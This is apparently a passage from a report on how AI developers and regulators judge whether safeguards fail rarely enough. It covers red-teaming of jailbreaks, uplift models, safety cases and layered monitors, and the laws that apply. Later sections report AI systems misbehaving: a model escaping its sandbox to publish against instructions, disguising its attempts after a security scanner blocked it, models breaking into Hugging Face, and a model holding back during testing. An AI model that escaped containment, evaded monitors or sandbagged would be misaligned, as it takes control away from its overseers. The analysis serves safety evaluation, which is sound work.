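Every estimate so far assumes a fixed mix of inputs, and an attacker can change the mix. If three million replies contain no failures, the average failure rate is probably below one in a million, but as in the pharmacy chatbot example, someone may still discover a jailbreak that works 95% of the time and send nothing else. Observing more ordinary traffic can't rule this out, because the jailbreak may be something no ordinary user would ever type.

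In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Nobody could have estimated how often this would happen from the cars' earlier mileage, because the frequency depended on how many people wanted to do it.

For a related reason, forecasting from near misses fails against attackers who adapt. The forecast predicts the worst result of n queries picked at random, but an attacker who uses each answer to adjust the next query may need only 50 tries to find something worse than a million ordinary users would. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may.

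Searching directly for the worst input avoids this problem. However, Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red teaming finds severe failures by concentrating on the prompts that cause them, so it can't give the probability of those failures under any independently chosen set of prompts. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by exploring the wrong inputs.

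The rule of three can still bound attackers' success rate if the trials are attacks. FAR.AI's limit of about 3 in 1,000 for random combinations of jailbreak techniques against Claude Fable 5 is an example. That limit applies to anyone who draws at random from the same collection of techniques, but not to an attacker who has even one new technique.

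## How the stakes of a use set the assurance required

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how much harm each failure does. A shop can tolerate a help desk that gets one answer in 100 wrong, but nobody would accept that rate from a machine that sets radiation doses. Uses with higher stakes therefore need more assurance, meaning a lower failure rate established with greater confidence.

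### Features that raise the stakes

Six features of a use matter most.

| Feature | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A wrong delivery date | A wrong dose of medicine |
| Reversibility | The shop refunds the customer | The patient dies |
| People exposed | One office | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Attackers | Little to gain from a failure | A criminal wants the forbidden answer |
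| Delay before harm is visible | A customer complains the same day | Nobody notices for years |
| Human check | An editor reads every draft | An agent acts on its own |

Delay matters because failures accumulate until somebody notices them. Suppose an update makes one answer in 1,000 harmful on a service that gives 100,000 answers a day. The service will give about 100 harmful answers if users complain on the first day, and about 9,000 if nobody notices for three months. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because the flattery was easy to see. A bias in software that ranks job applicants could go unnoticed for much longer, since each applicant sees only their own result.

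A person who checks the output can stop a failure before it does harm. If a pharmacist catches nine in ten wrong doses, the system she uses can make ten times as many mistakes as an unchecked one for the same harm to patients. But people tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. A hospital that relies on the pharmacist should therefore plant some errors and count how many she catches.

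Where attackers are likely, the worst-case failure rate matters more than the average one.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act contains a similar list of criteria, which the European Commission must consider before it adds a new use to the Act's high-risk category. They include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether a human can override the system and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Unlike the table, the article also covers whether people can opt out and whether age, status or lack of knowledge makes them vulnerable. A jobseeker, for example, usually can't refuse an employer's screening software. Article 7 doesn't mention attackers or delay, perhaps because legislators were thinking mainly of systems that make decisions about people.

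### Calculating a tolerable failure rate

Some of these features can go into a formula:

**Tolerable failure rate** = tolerable harm ÷ (number of uses × harm per failure)

Harm per failure is an average over all failures, including the many that do no damage. The three examples below use invented numbers.

A shop's help desk handles 300,000 chats a year. A wrong answer costs the shop $20 on average in refunds and staff time, and the owner will accept $60,000 a year in such losses. The tolerable failure rate is:

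60,000 ÷ (300,000 × 20) = 1 in 100

A mental-health chatbot has a million users, who each have one conversation a week. In 1% of conversations the user is at risk of suicide, which makes 520,000 such conversations a year. (That is well above OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, but a mental-health service would presumably attract more people at risk.) One bad reply in 1,000 contributes to a death, and the operator decides that it could tolerate at most one such death in ten years, or 0.1 a year:

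0.1 ÷ (520,000 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 5,200

A general model knows enough biology to help with a mass-casualty attack. Each year, 100 people make a serious attempt to get that help. Each success adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, so the expected harm per failure is ten deaths. With the same tolerance of 0.1 deaths a year:

0.1 ÷ (100 × 10) = 1 in 10,000

| | Help desk | Mental-health chatbot | General model |
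|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures per year at that rate | 3,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Trials without a failure needed to show it | 300 | 15,600 | 30,000 |

The last row comes from the rule of three. The rates for the chatbot and the general model differ by only a factor of two, but the general model is far harder to test. For the general model, one "use" is an attacker's whole campaign, which could be 1,000 messages over several weeks. If each message had an independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Each of the 30,000 trials would have to be a separate campaign by people as capable and determined as a real attacker, which no tester could arrange.

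The AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, which suggests that good attackers succeed much more often than 1 time in 10,000. A developer that can't get the failure rate low enough has to reduce something else in the formula. It can let fewer people use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, or remove dangerous knowledge from the model so that each failure does less harm.

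The amount of testing needed also depends on which conversations are counted. The chatbot's limit of 1 failure in 5,200 applies to conversations with users at risk. Over all 52 million conversations a year, the same 100 failures are a rate of 1 in 520,000, and testers would need about 1.6 million ordinary conversations without a failure to demonstrate it. They would need only a hundredth as many if they concentrated on conversations in which a failure could do harm, provided they could make those conversations realistic.

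Nobody knows the true inputs for the general model. If a successful jailbreak added a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would be tolerable, but if it added a 1 in 10 chance, the limit would be 1 in a million. The laboratory trial with novices supports a small added chance, but only for novices using mid-2025 models. The formula is still useful because whoever approves a release must state these guesses to apply it, and others can then dispute them.

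The formula also treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths as no worse than a 1 in 10 chance of one death. Many people would consider the first much worse, since a catastrophe can overwhelm hospitals and governments. Anyone who agrees should set the tolerable harm lower for the general model than for the chatbot.

### When live failures are an acceptable way to learn

Companies find many faults only after release. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a fault does before the company diagnoses it, which is roughly the number of failures needed to notice and diagnose the fault multiplied by the harm per failure.

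For the help desk, ten failures cost $200 and occur in little more than a day. The shop therefore has little reason to spend months testing for faults that its customers would report within days.

At the tolerable rate, the mental-health chatbot would give ten bad replies in about five weeks, and together they would carry about a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a death. Monitoring real conversations seems justified here because some faults won't appear in simulated ones, but only after the operator has found the faults it can through testing. The operator also has to recognise bad replies from the conversations themselves, because they would contribute to a death only once every ten years on average, and the operator might never hear of it.

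For the general model, ten failures would cause an expected 100 deaths. At the tolerable rate, they would take 1,000 years, so a decade without an attack would look the same whether the true rate was 1 in 10,000 or several times worse. Even one failure would be too many, but a developer can still learn from near misses, such as a blocked request that came close to working, and from testers who break the system before a criminal does.

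Releasing a system in stages is a compromise. If the chatbot started with 10,000 users instead of a million, a fault would reach a hundredth as many people before the operator found it, but the operator would take a hundred times as long to see ten failures. The trial also has to measure the right thing, and OpenAI's small trial of its GPT-4o update did not.

### How engineers grade assurance

Engineers in other industries have for decades derived safety requirements from the amount of harm considered tolerable. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades equipment such as the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

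| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, for equipment in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

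Suppose pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it, which calls for SIL 3.

Aviation regulators use a similar scale. A catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour. Regulators derived this number from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them. Less serious failures have looser limits. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure,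 however unlikely the fault is.

Like the plant's shutdown system, a safeguard on an AI model does nothing most of the time but has to work when somebody makes a dangerous request. On OpenAI's challenging examples, the safeguards on GPT-5.6 missed about 1 in 19 harmful cases in biology, which would fall in the band for SIL 1. In cybersecurity they missed about 1 in 5, which is too many for any level. Ordinary harmful requests are probably easier to catch, and the model may refuse some of what its filters miss, but both miss rates are far above what SIL 3 allows.

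A single number like "1 in 19" is much less meaningful for a filter than for a reactor's pressure valve, though. A valve fails because a part wears out or sticks, and its manufacturer can estimate how often that happens from thousands of similar valves. A filter faces attackers who look for the requests it misses.

Engineers also can't measure software failure rates as low as these standards require, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Both industries therefore grade software mainly by how carefully its makers built it. At the strictest levels, the makers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test every part of that code. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text, and no line of code corresponds to "refuse to help with weapons". An aircraft's makers also know what it is for, whereas users keep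 finding new uses for a general model, so there is no complete list of requirements to trace.

The order of work does carry over. Engineers decide how much harm is tolerable before they look at the test results, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that whatever the system achieved was good enough.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for some uses than for others. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. It can also count as high-risk if its maker intends it for a sensitive area. The law firm Cooley's examples of these areas include employment, education, law enforcement, credit and biometrics.

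Article 72 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter IX*) requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. *Recital 155* adds that they should report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

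In practice these duties haven't started. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. It explains that the technical standards were late and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance, which made the burden on companies heavier than legislators had expected. These are the dates now in force, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

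| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended Article 72 instead provides for guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a component that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

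Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents. They can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a signatory must define risk levels in advance, say which are acceptable, set a safety margin, and release the model only if its risk is acceptable with that margin included. The code also sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death.

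The Act sets different requirements for the three examples. The shop's help desk mostly has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The general model's developer already has to test it adversarially. The requirements for the mental-health chatbot depend on how its maker sells it. If it is sold as a treatment, it is probably a medical device, and the high-risk rules will apply from August 2028. If it is sold as a friendly companion, those rules may not apply, although the same unhappy people might use it.

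One recent European rule comes close to setting a standard for safeguards against attack. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatably get such material from it and its maker lacks adequate safeguards. According to the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. It doesn't define "sufficiently", so courts and regulators may set the tolerable rate.

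California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company with a lax framework could comply fully.

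The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software according to what its maker intends it to do. A company needs the agency's permission to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but usually not to sell a general assistant that some people use for the same purpose. US law also exempts some software that advises doctors if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice, so a human check can reduce the legal requirements as well as the harm. The FDA asked outside advisers about generative AI devices in November 2024, and a year later about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression. By then it had authorised well over 1,000 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI for mental health.

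None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate. They require companies to test, monitor, report and explain themselves, but leave others to set the limit.

### Developers' own thresholds

OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework sets a similar threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI then sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do.

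| Tier | Biological and chemical threats | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | Someone with basic training could create a known threat | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | An expert could create a dangerous new threat, or the model could do all the work itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help |

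Three of OpenAI's rules make the framework stricter than the table suggests. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having reached it. It treats the abilities its testers draw out of a model as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. And in biology it defines tier 2 by comparison with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a model still counts as tier 2 after a competitor releases an equally dangerous one. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, gives a score of zero to anything that existing tools can do.

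Under its framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels". The framework defines how bad a failure has to be to count as severe but gives no figure for how much expected harm OpenAI would tolerate, so outsiders can't calculate how low its safeguards' failure rate needs to be. OpenAI does commit to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, which is the beginning of a safety case.

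OpenAI expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release to address harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and describes its approach as exploratory. There is good reason to monitor, since a propaganda campaign can look harmless one message at a time. But this approach means learning from failures in live use, which is a serious drawback for elections because they are hard to rerun.

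On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The formula supports his reasoning. If a new model could do ten times as much damage when its safeguards fail, its classifier has to fail a tenth as often as one that was good enough for the old model.

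News reports sometimes confuse this pause on releases with a training delay that Amodei announced the same day. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Unlike the training delay, which has a date attached, the pause on releases ends when the classifiers meet Anthropic's standard. Outsiders can't check whether the classifiers meet it unless the company publishes its target recall and false-positive rate.

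The pause is nonetheless fairly strong evidence that the standard is real, because it costs Anthropic money. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company previously held back Mythos for four months. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but calls even Anthropic's level of caution "woefully inadequate" for a company trying to build superintelligence.

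### The cost of demanding too much

A stricter standard isn't always safer. Its most visible drawback is that the system refuses legitimate work. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, for example, the student with the dying yeast would probably have had to use a weaker model. Security staff had the same trouble after Anthropic tightened Fable's cyber safeguards. A defender who can't get help finding a flaw may leave it open for an attacker.

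Delaying a release can also do harm. Suppose the operator of the mental-health chatbot could spend another year on testing and cut its failures by 90%, which would lower the deaths they cause from 0.1 a year to 0.01. If the chatbot would have prevented five suicides during that year by getting people to a crisis line, the delay would lead to five deaths, and the extra testing, which saves 0.09 lives a year, would take more than 50 years to save as many. The delay does no harm if the chatbot prevents no suicides, so the argument for releasing early depends on evidence that the product helps. Companies should have to supply that evidence just as they supply evidence of safety. Under the EU's Article 7, the size and likelihood of a system's benefits also count.

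*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for disease, expects AI to speed up that work enormously and considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. His company profits if there is no halt, but he also wants development to go more slowly than it does now. General benefits to medicine are a weaker reason to release any particular model to everyone, since a developer can give researchers access first.

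A stricter filter can also drive users to a less safe rival. Suppose the filter halves the chatbot's failures, from 100 a year to about 50, but 5% of the conversations with people at risk move to a rival that fails once in 100 conversations. Those 26,000 conversations would produce 260 failures, so the total would triple to about 310. The stricter filter does more harm than good if more than about 1% of these conversations move. The operator would see only the improvement, because its records don't include the rival's failures.

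This objection is weaker for the most dangerous abilities. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon gets less of it if they have to use a less capable model. But this advantage may not last. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking within about five months of Mythos 5's release. Strict safeguards on the best model can therefore delay attackers by months, giving defenders time to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to find. The delay is worth a good deal of inconvenience in cybersecurity, where people can repair software quickly. It helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to prepare.

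## Combining both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A developer claiming that its safeguards delay attackers for long enough has to connect test results, usage records and an estimate of harm in one argument, which engineers call a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

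The simplest safety case for misuse is that the model isn't capable enough to help with anything very dangerous. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. The UK AI Security Institute set out five steps for doing this in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in 2025:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, and who might attempt it.
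2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan how to keep checking them after release.
5. Argue that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

These steps don't explain how to get from a test result to a decision, a problem the AI Security Institute takes up in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one answer. Three of its six authors work at the institute. The paper sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might make for an AI assistant, and the main claim is that the assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, T.

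### Measuring attackers' effort

The threat model is a person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards).

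Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they had gotten answered after a given number of hours. The developer combines and extends these curves to estimate how long an attacker would need for a whole project.

Banning the red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

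The red-teamers have to be at least as good at breaking safeguards as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them large sums for success and let them look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. The red-teamers shouldn't own shares in the company, because their success might delay a release they would profit from.

### From effort to expected harm

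The developer puts the result into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what people could do without it:

**Added harm** = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the guarded assistant − chance of success with no assistant)

Safeguards lower the chance of success by making the same progress take longer, so that more attackers give up first.

In a small example with invented numbers, 50 novices start an attempt each year, and half of those still trying give up every three months. Finishing takes 24 months without AI and 6 months with an unguarded assistant. Most attacks fail and a few kill many people, so each person who finishes causes two deaths on average. The company sets T at two added deaths a year.

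An attacker needs 300 answers, and the red team took seven hours to get each one. That is 2,100 hours, or about 12 months of full-time work, so finishing with the guarded assistant takes 18 months. The share of attackers who last t months is 0.5^(t/3), which gives:

- no assistant: 0.5^8 ≈ 0.4%
- guarded assistant: 0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%
- unguarded assistant: 0.5^2 = 25%

Added harm = 50 × 2 × (0.0156 − 0.0039) ≈ 1.2 deaths a year

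The assistant passes. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the harm per success | 2.3 |
| The unguarded assistant needs 3 months instead of 6 | 2.7 |
| Safeguards cost attackers 6 months instead of 12 | 5.9 |
| Half of the attackers give up every 6 months instead of every 3 | 6.3 |
| A public jailbreak removes the delay completely | 24.6 |

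A twofold error in estimating the attackers' patience changes the conclusion more than the same error in any other estimate. A red team can't measure that patience because its members are paid to continue. Usage records give some evidence, such as how long people keep trying after a refusal. But most people who test a chatbot's limits are probably just curious, and the developer can't identify the few who aren't from the records, so it has to rely mainly on expert guesses. The delay matters nearly as much and can change far more, since one published jailbreak could reduce it from a year to almost nothing.

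Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. For instance, it assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a helpful assistant might lead more people to try. A developer can correct for this by making worst-case assumptions, but a developer who always does so will raise alarms about safe systems too.

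### Keeping the argument true after release

Many more people can attack a system once it is public. In the example safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above T.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a one-month response is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears long after release. Risk rose quickly but took three months to pass the threshold, so a month was enough. A month would be much too slow if a jailbreak let someone do serious harm within days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

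For checks after release, Clymer and colleagues mostly suggest further testing, but usage records can also provide evidence against the argument. The table lists four of the argument's claims, each with the evidence Clymer and colleagues suggest and an event that would cast doubt on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence before release | A reason to doubt it after release |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | Investigators find someone using another route |
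| The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | Experts' judgement | Banned accounts asked for different things |
| The red team is better than novice attackers | Credentials, pay and access | Amateurs find a jailbreak it missed |
| The developer can respond within a month | Written policy | A real fix takes longer |

Two of these claims and the inputs to the uplift model rest on expert judgement alone. This makes the records more valuable, because they are one of the few ways to find out if the experts were wrong.

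### How logs and tests improve each other

A filter that misses most of an attacker's messages can still help detect a search for a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 messages and the filter flags only 2% of them. The account would collect about 20 flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sent as many messages would collect about one. If reviewers looked at every account with at least ten flags, they would have a more than 99% chance of reviewing the attacker's account, and about a one in nine million chance of reviewing that harmless user's account.

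In practice, false alarms aren't spread so evenly. The student with the dying yeast might get flagged all term because all her questions are about growing microbes. An attacker can also use several accounts, or copy a published jailbreak with little searching of their own. So the example safety case has people attack the bans and identity checks as well as the filters.

Fast patching matters because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak until it is patched. If one took seven hours to find and was never patched, the attacker would need only seven hours of searching, not the 2,100 in the worked example. Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards are updated every 24 hours and that a novice can use about three answers a day. An attacker who needs 300 answers would then need 100 jailbreaks, or 700 hours of searching. If each patch took 30 days, the attacker would need only four jailbreaks,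 or 28 hours. Even with daily patches, the added harm would be about 9.5 deaths a year, well above the threshold, unless each new jailbreak were harder to find than the last. A patch may also block only the reported technique, which limits what the 99% figure for Claude Fable 5's new classifier shows.

Developers can also find cases in logs that nobody had thought to test. OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then work out whether the assistant caused it. The assistant is about twice as likely to break the company's rules for model behaviour in such conversations. The method probably wouldn't have caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, though, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

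### Replaying real conversations

Developers can use records of past conversations to test a new model before release by replaying those conversations with it. The earlier results from Williams and colleagues concerned how accurately replay predicts failure rates, but for a release decision it may be enough to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Among 13 cases in which the rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7.

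Replay also reduces test awareness. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites involved have since changed, and repeating the agent's actions on live systems could do damage. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones rarely made mistakes. Once the simulating model was given the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, the judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

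OpenAI estimates that replay can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a popular service, messages from the 50 attackers a year in the worked example would be far rarer than that. Replay can therefore support claims about ordinary failures, but it adds almost nothing to the case that a system is safe from catastrophic misuse. That case still depends on adversarial tests.

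Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise, because OpenAI and other developers generally can't share private chats. Outsiders can instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats, but predictions from it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company monitored this limited use and saw kinds of misbehaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

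In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on the coding site GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, was meant to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it.

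In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and openly explained that it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking actions one at a time wasn't enough.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new adversarial tests from the failures it had seen.
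- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

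This is a good example of how monitoring a system in use can find problems that tests missed and lead to new tests. The replay is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI gives no numbers and warns that a replayed session won't necessarily go wrong in the same way. The replay also used the situations that had prompted the redesign, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command had no effect only because it timed out, and an outside reviewer might have rated it as more severe.

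### A review before each stage

Also in July, during an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The July monitoring repair had covered staff use of one model, whereas the break-in happened during a test. OpenAI now monitors nearly all use of its most advanced models, inside and outside the company, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

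In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers would review each document, and that any one could veto the run.

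OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. Before public release, reviewers also review the alerts from staff use again, so monitoring during staff use provides evidence for the release decision.

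The requirement is stricter than a promise to run tests, since somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough. But OpenAI still gives no figure like T, and it reviews its own evidence, though it has started to bring in some outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company.

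### When two layers fail together

OpenAI's approach relies on several layers of protection, but these may fail on the same inputs, as the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli described tended to. For two layers:

**Chance that both fail** = chance that the model complies × chance that the filter misses an attack the model complied with

Suppose a model complies with 1 attack in 100, and its filter misses 1 attack in 20. If the failures are independent, 1 attack in 2,000 gets through. But if the filter misses half of the attacks the model complies with, 1 in 200 gets through, even though each layer's overall failure rate is unchanged.

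A developer can estimate the filter's miss rate by collecting attacks that work with the filter switched off, then running them through it. If the filter catches 60 out of 60, the rule of three puts its miss rate on such attacks below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The 60 attacks have to be different, since variations on one trick would mostly succeed or fail together. A new attack designed to beat the model and the filter at once could still succeed more often, so red-teamers need to attack the complete system too.

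Layers can also depend on each other in less visible ways. In the example safety case, the output classifier blocks harmful answers, supplies much of the evidence for bans and finds jailbreaks to patch. If it can't recognise a new way of disguising harmful content, all three protections can fail at once. The developer would then need to hear about the jailbreak from someone else, which is a strong reason to pay outsiders to report jailbreaks.

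The two kinds of evidence can also share a weakness. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies of other GPT-5 models, with the same instructions before and after release. This makes the two sets of figures comparable, but if the grader misses some kind of harm, that harm will be missing from both, and the prediction will look accurate. Human reviewers, or a grader from another company, would be a better check, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

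OpenAI had a partial failure of this kind in September 2026, when a research model got limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the training job ran for about another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. The monitor was independent enough of the containment to detect the breach, but this did little good while nobody could stop the model.

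OpenAI has since added blocks at two separate layers of the network. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. The system doesn't depend on a stop function in each researcher's own program, and it also stops the models' output if it breaks down.

Separate designs are a reason to expect the layers to be independent, but a developer still has to test whether they are. It could disable one layer at a time in a contained trial, have red-teamers attack the remaining layers, and record whether those layers detect the attack and stop it in time. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack its containment continually. People should also make some of the attacks, because a model may miss the same weaknesses as the model it is testing, or hold back as GPT-6 Astra did.
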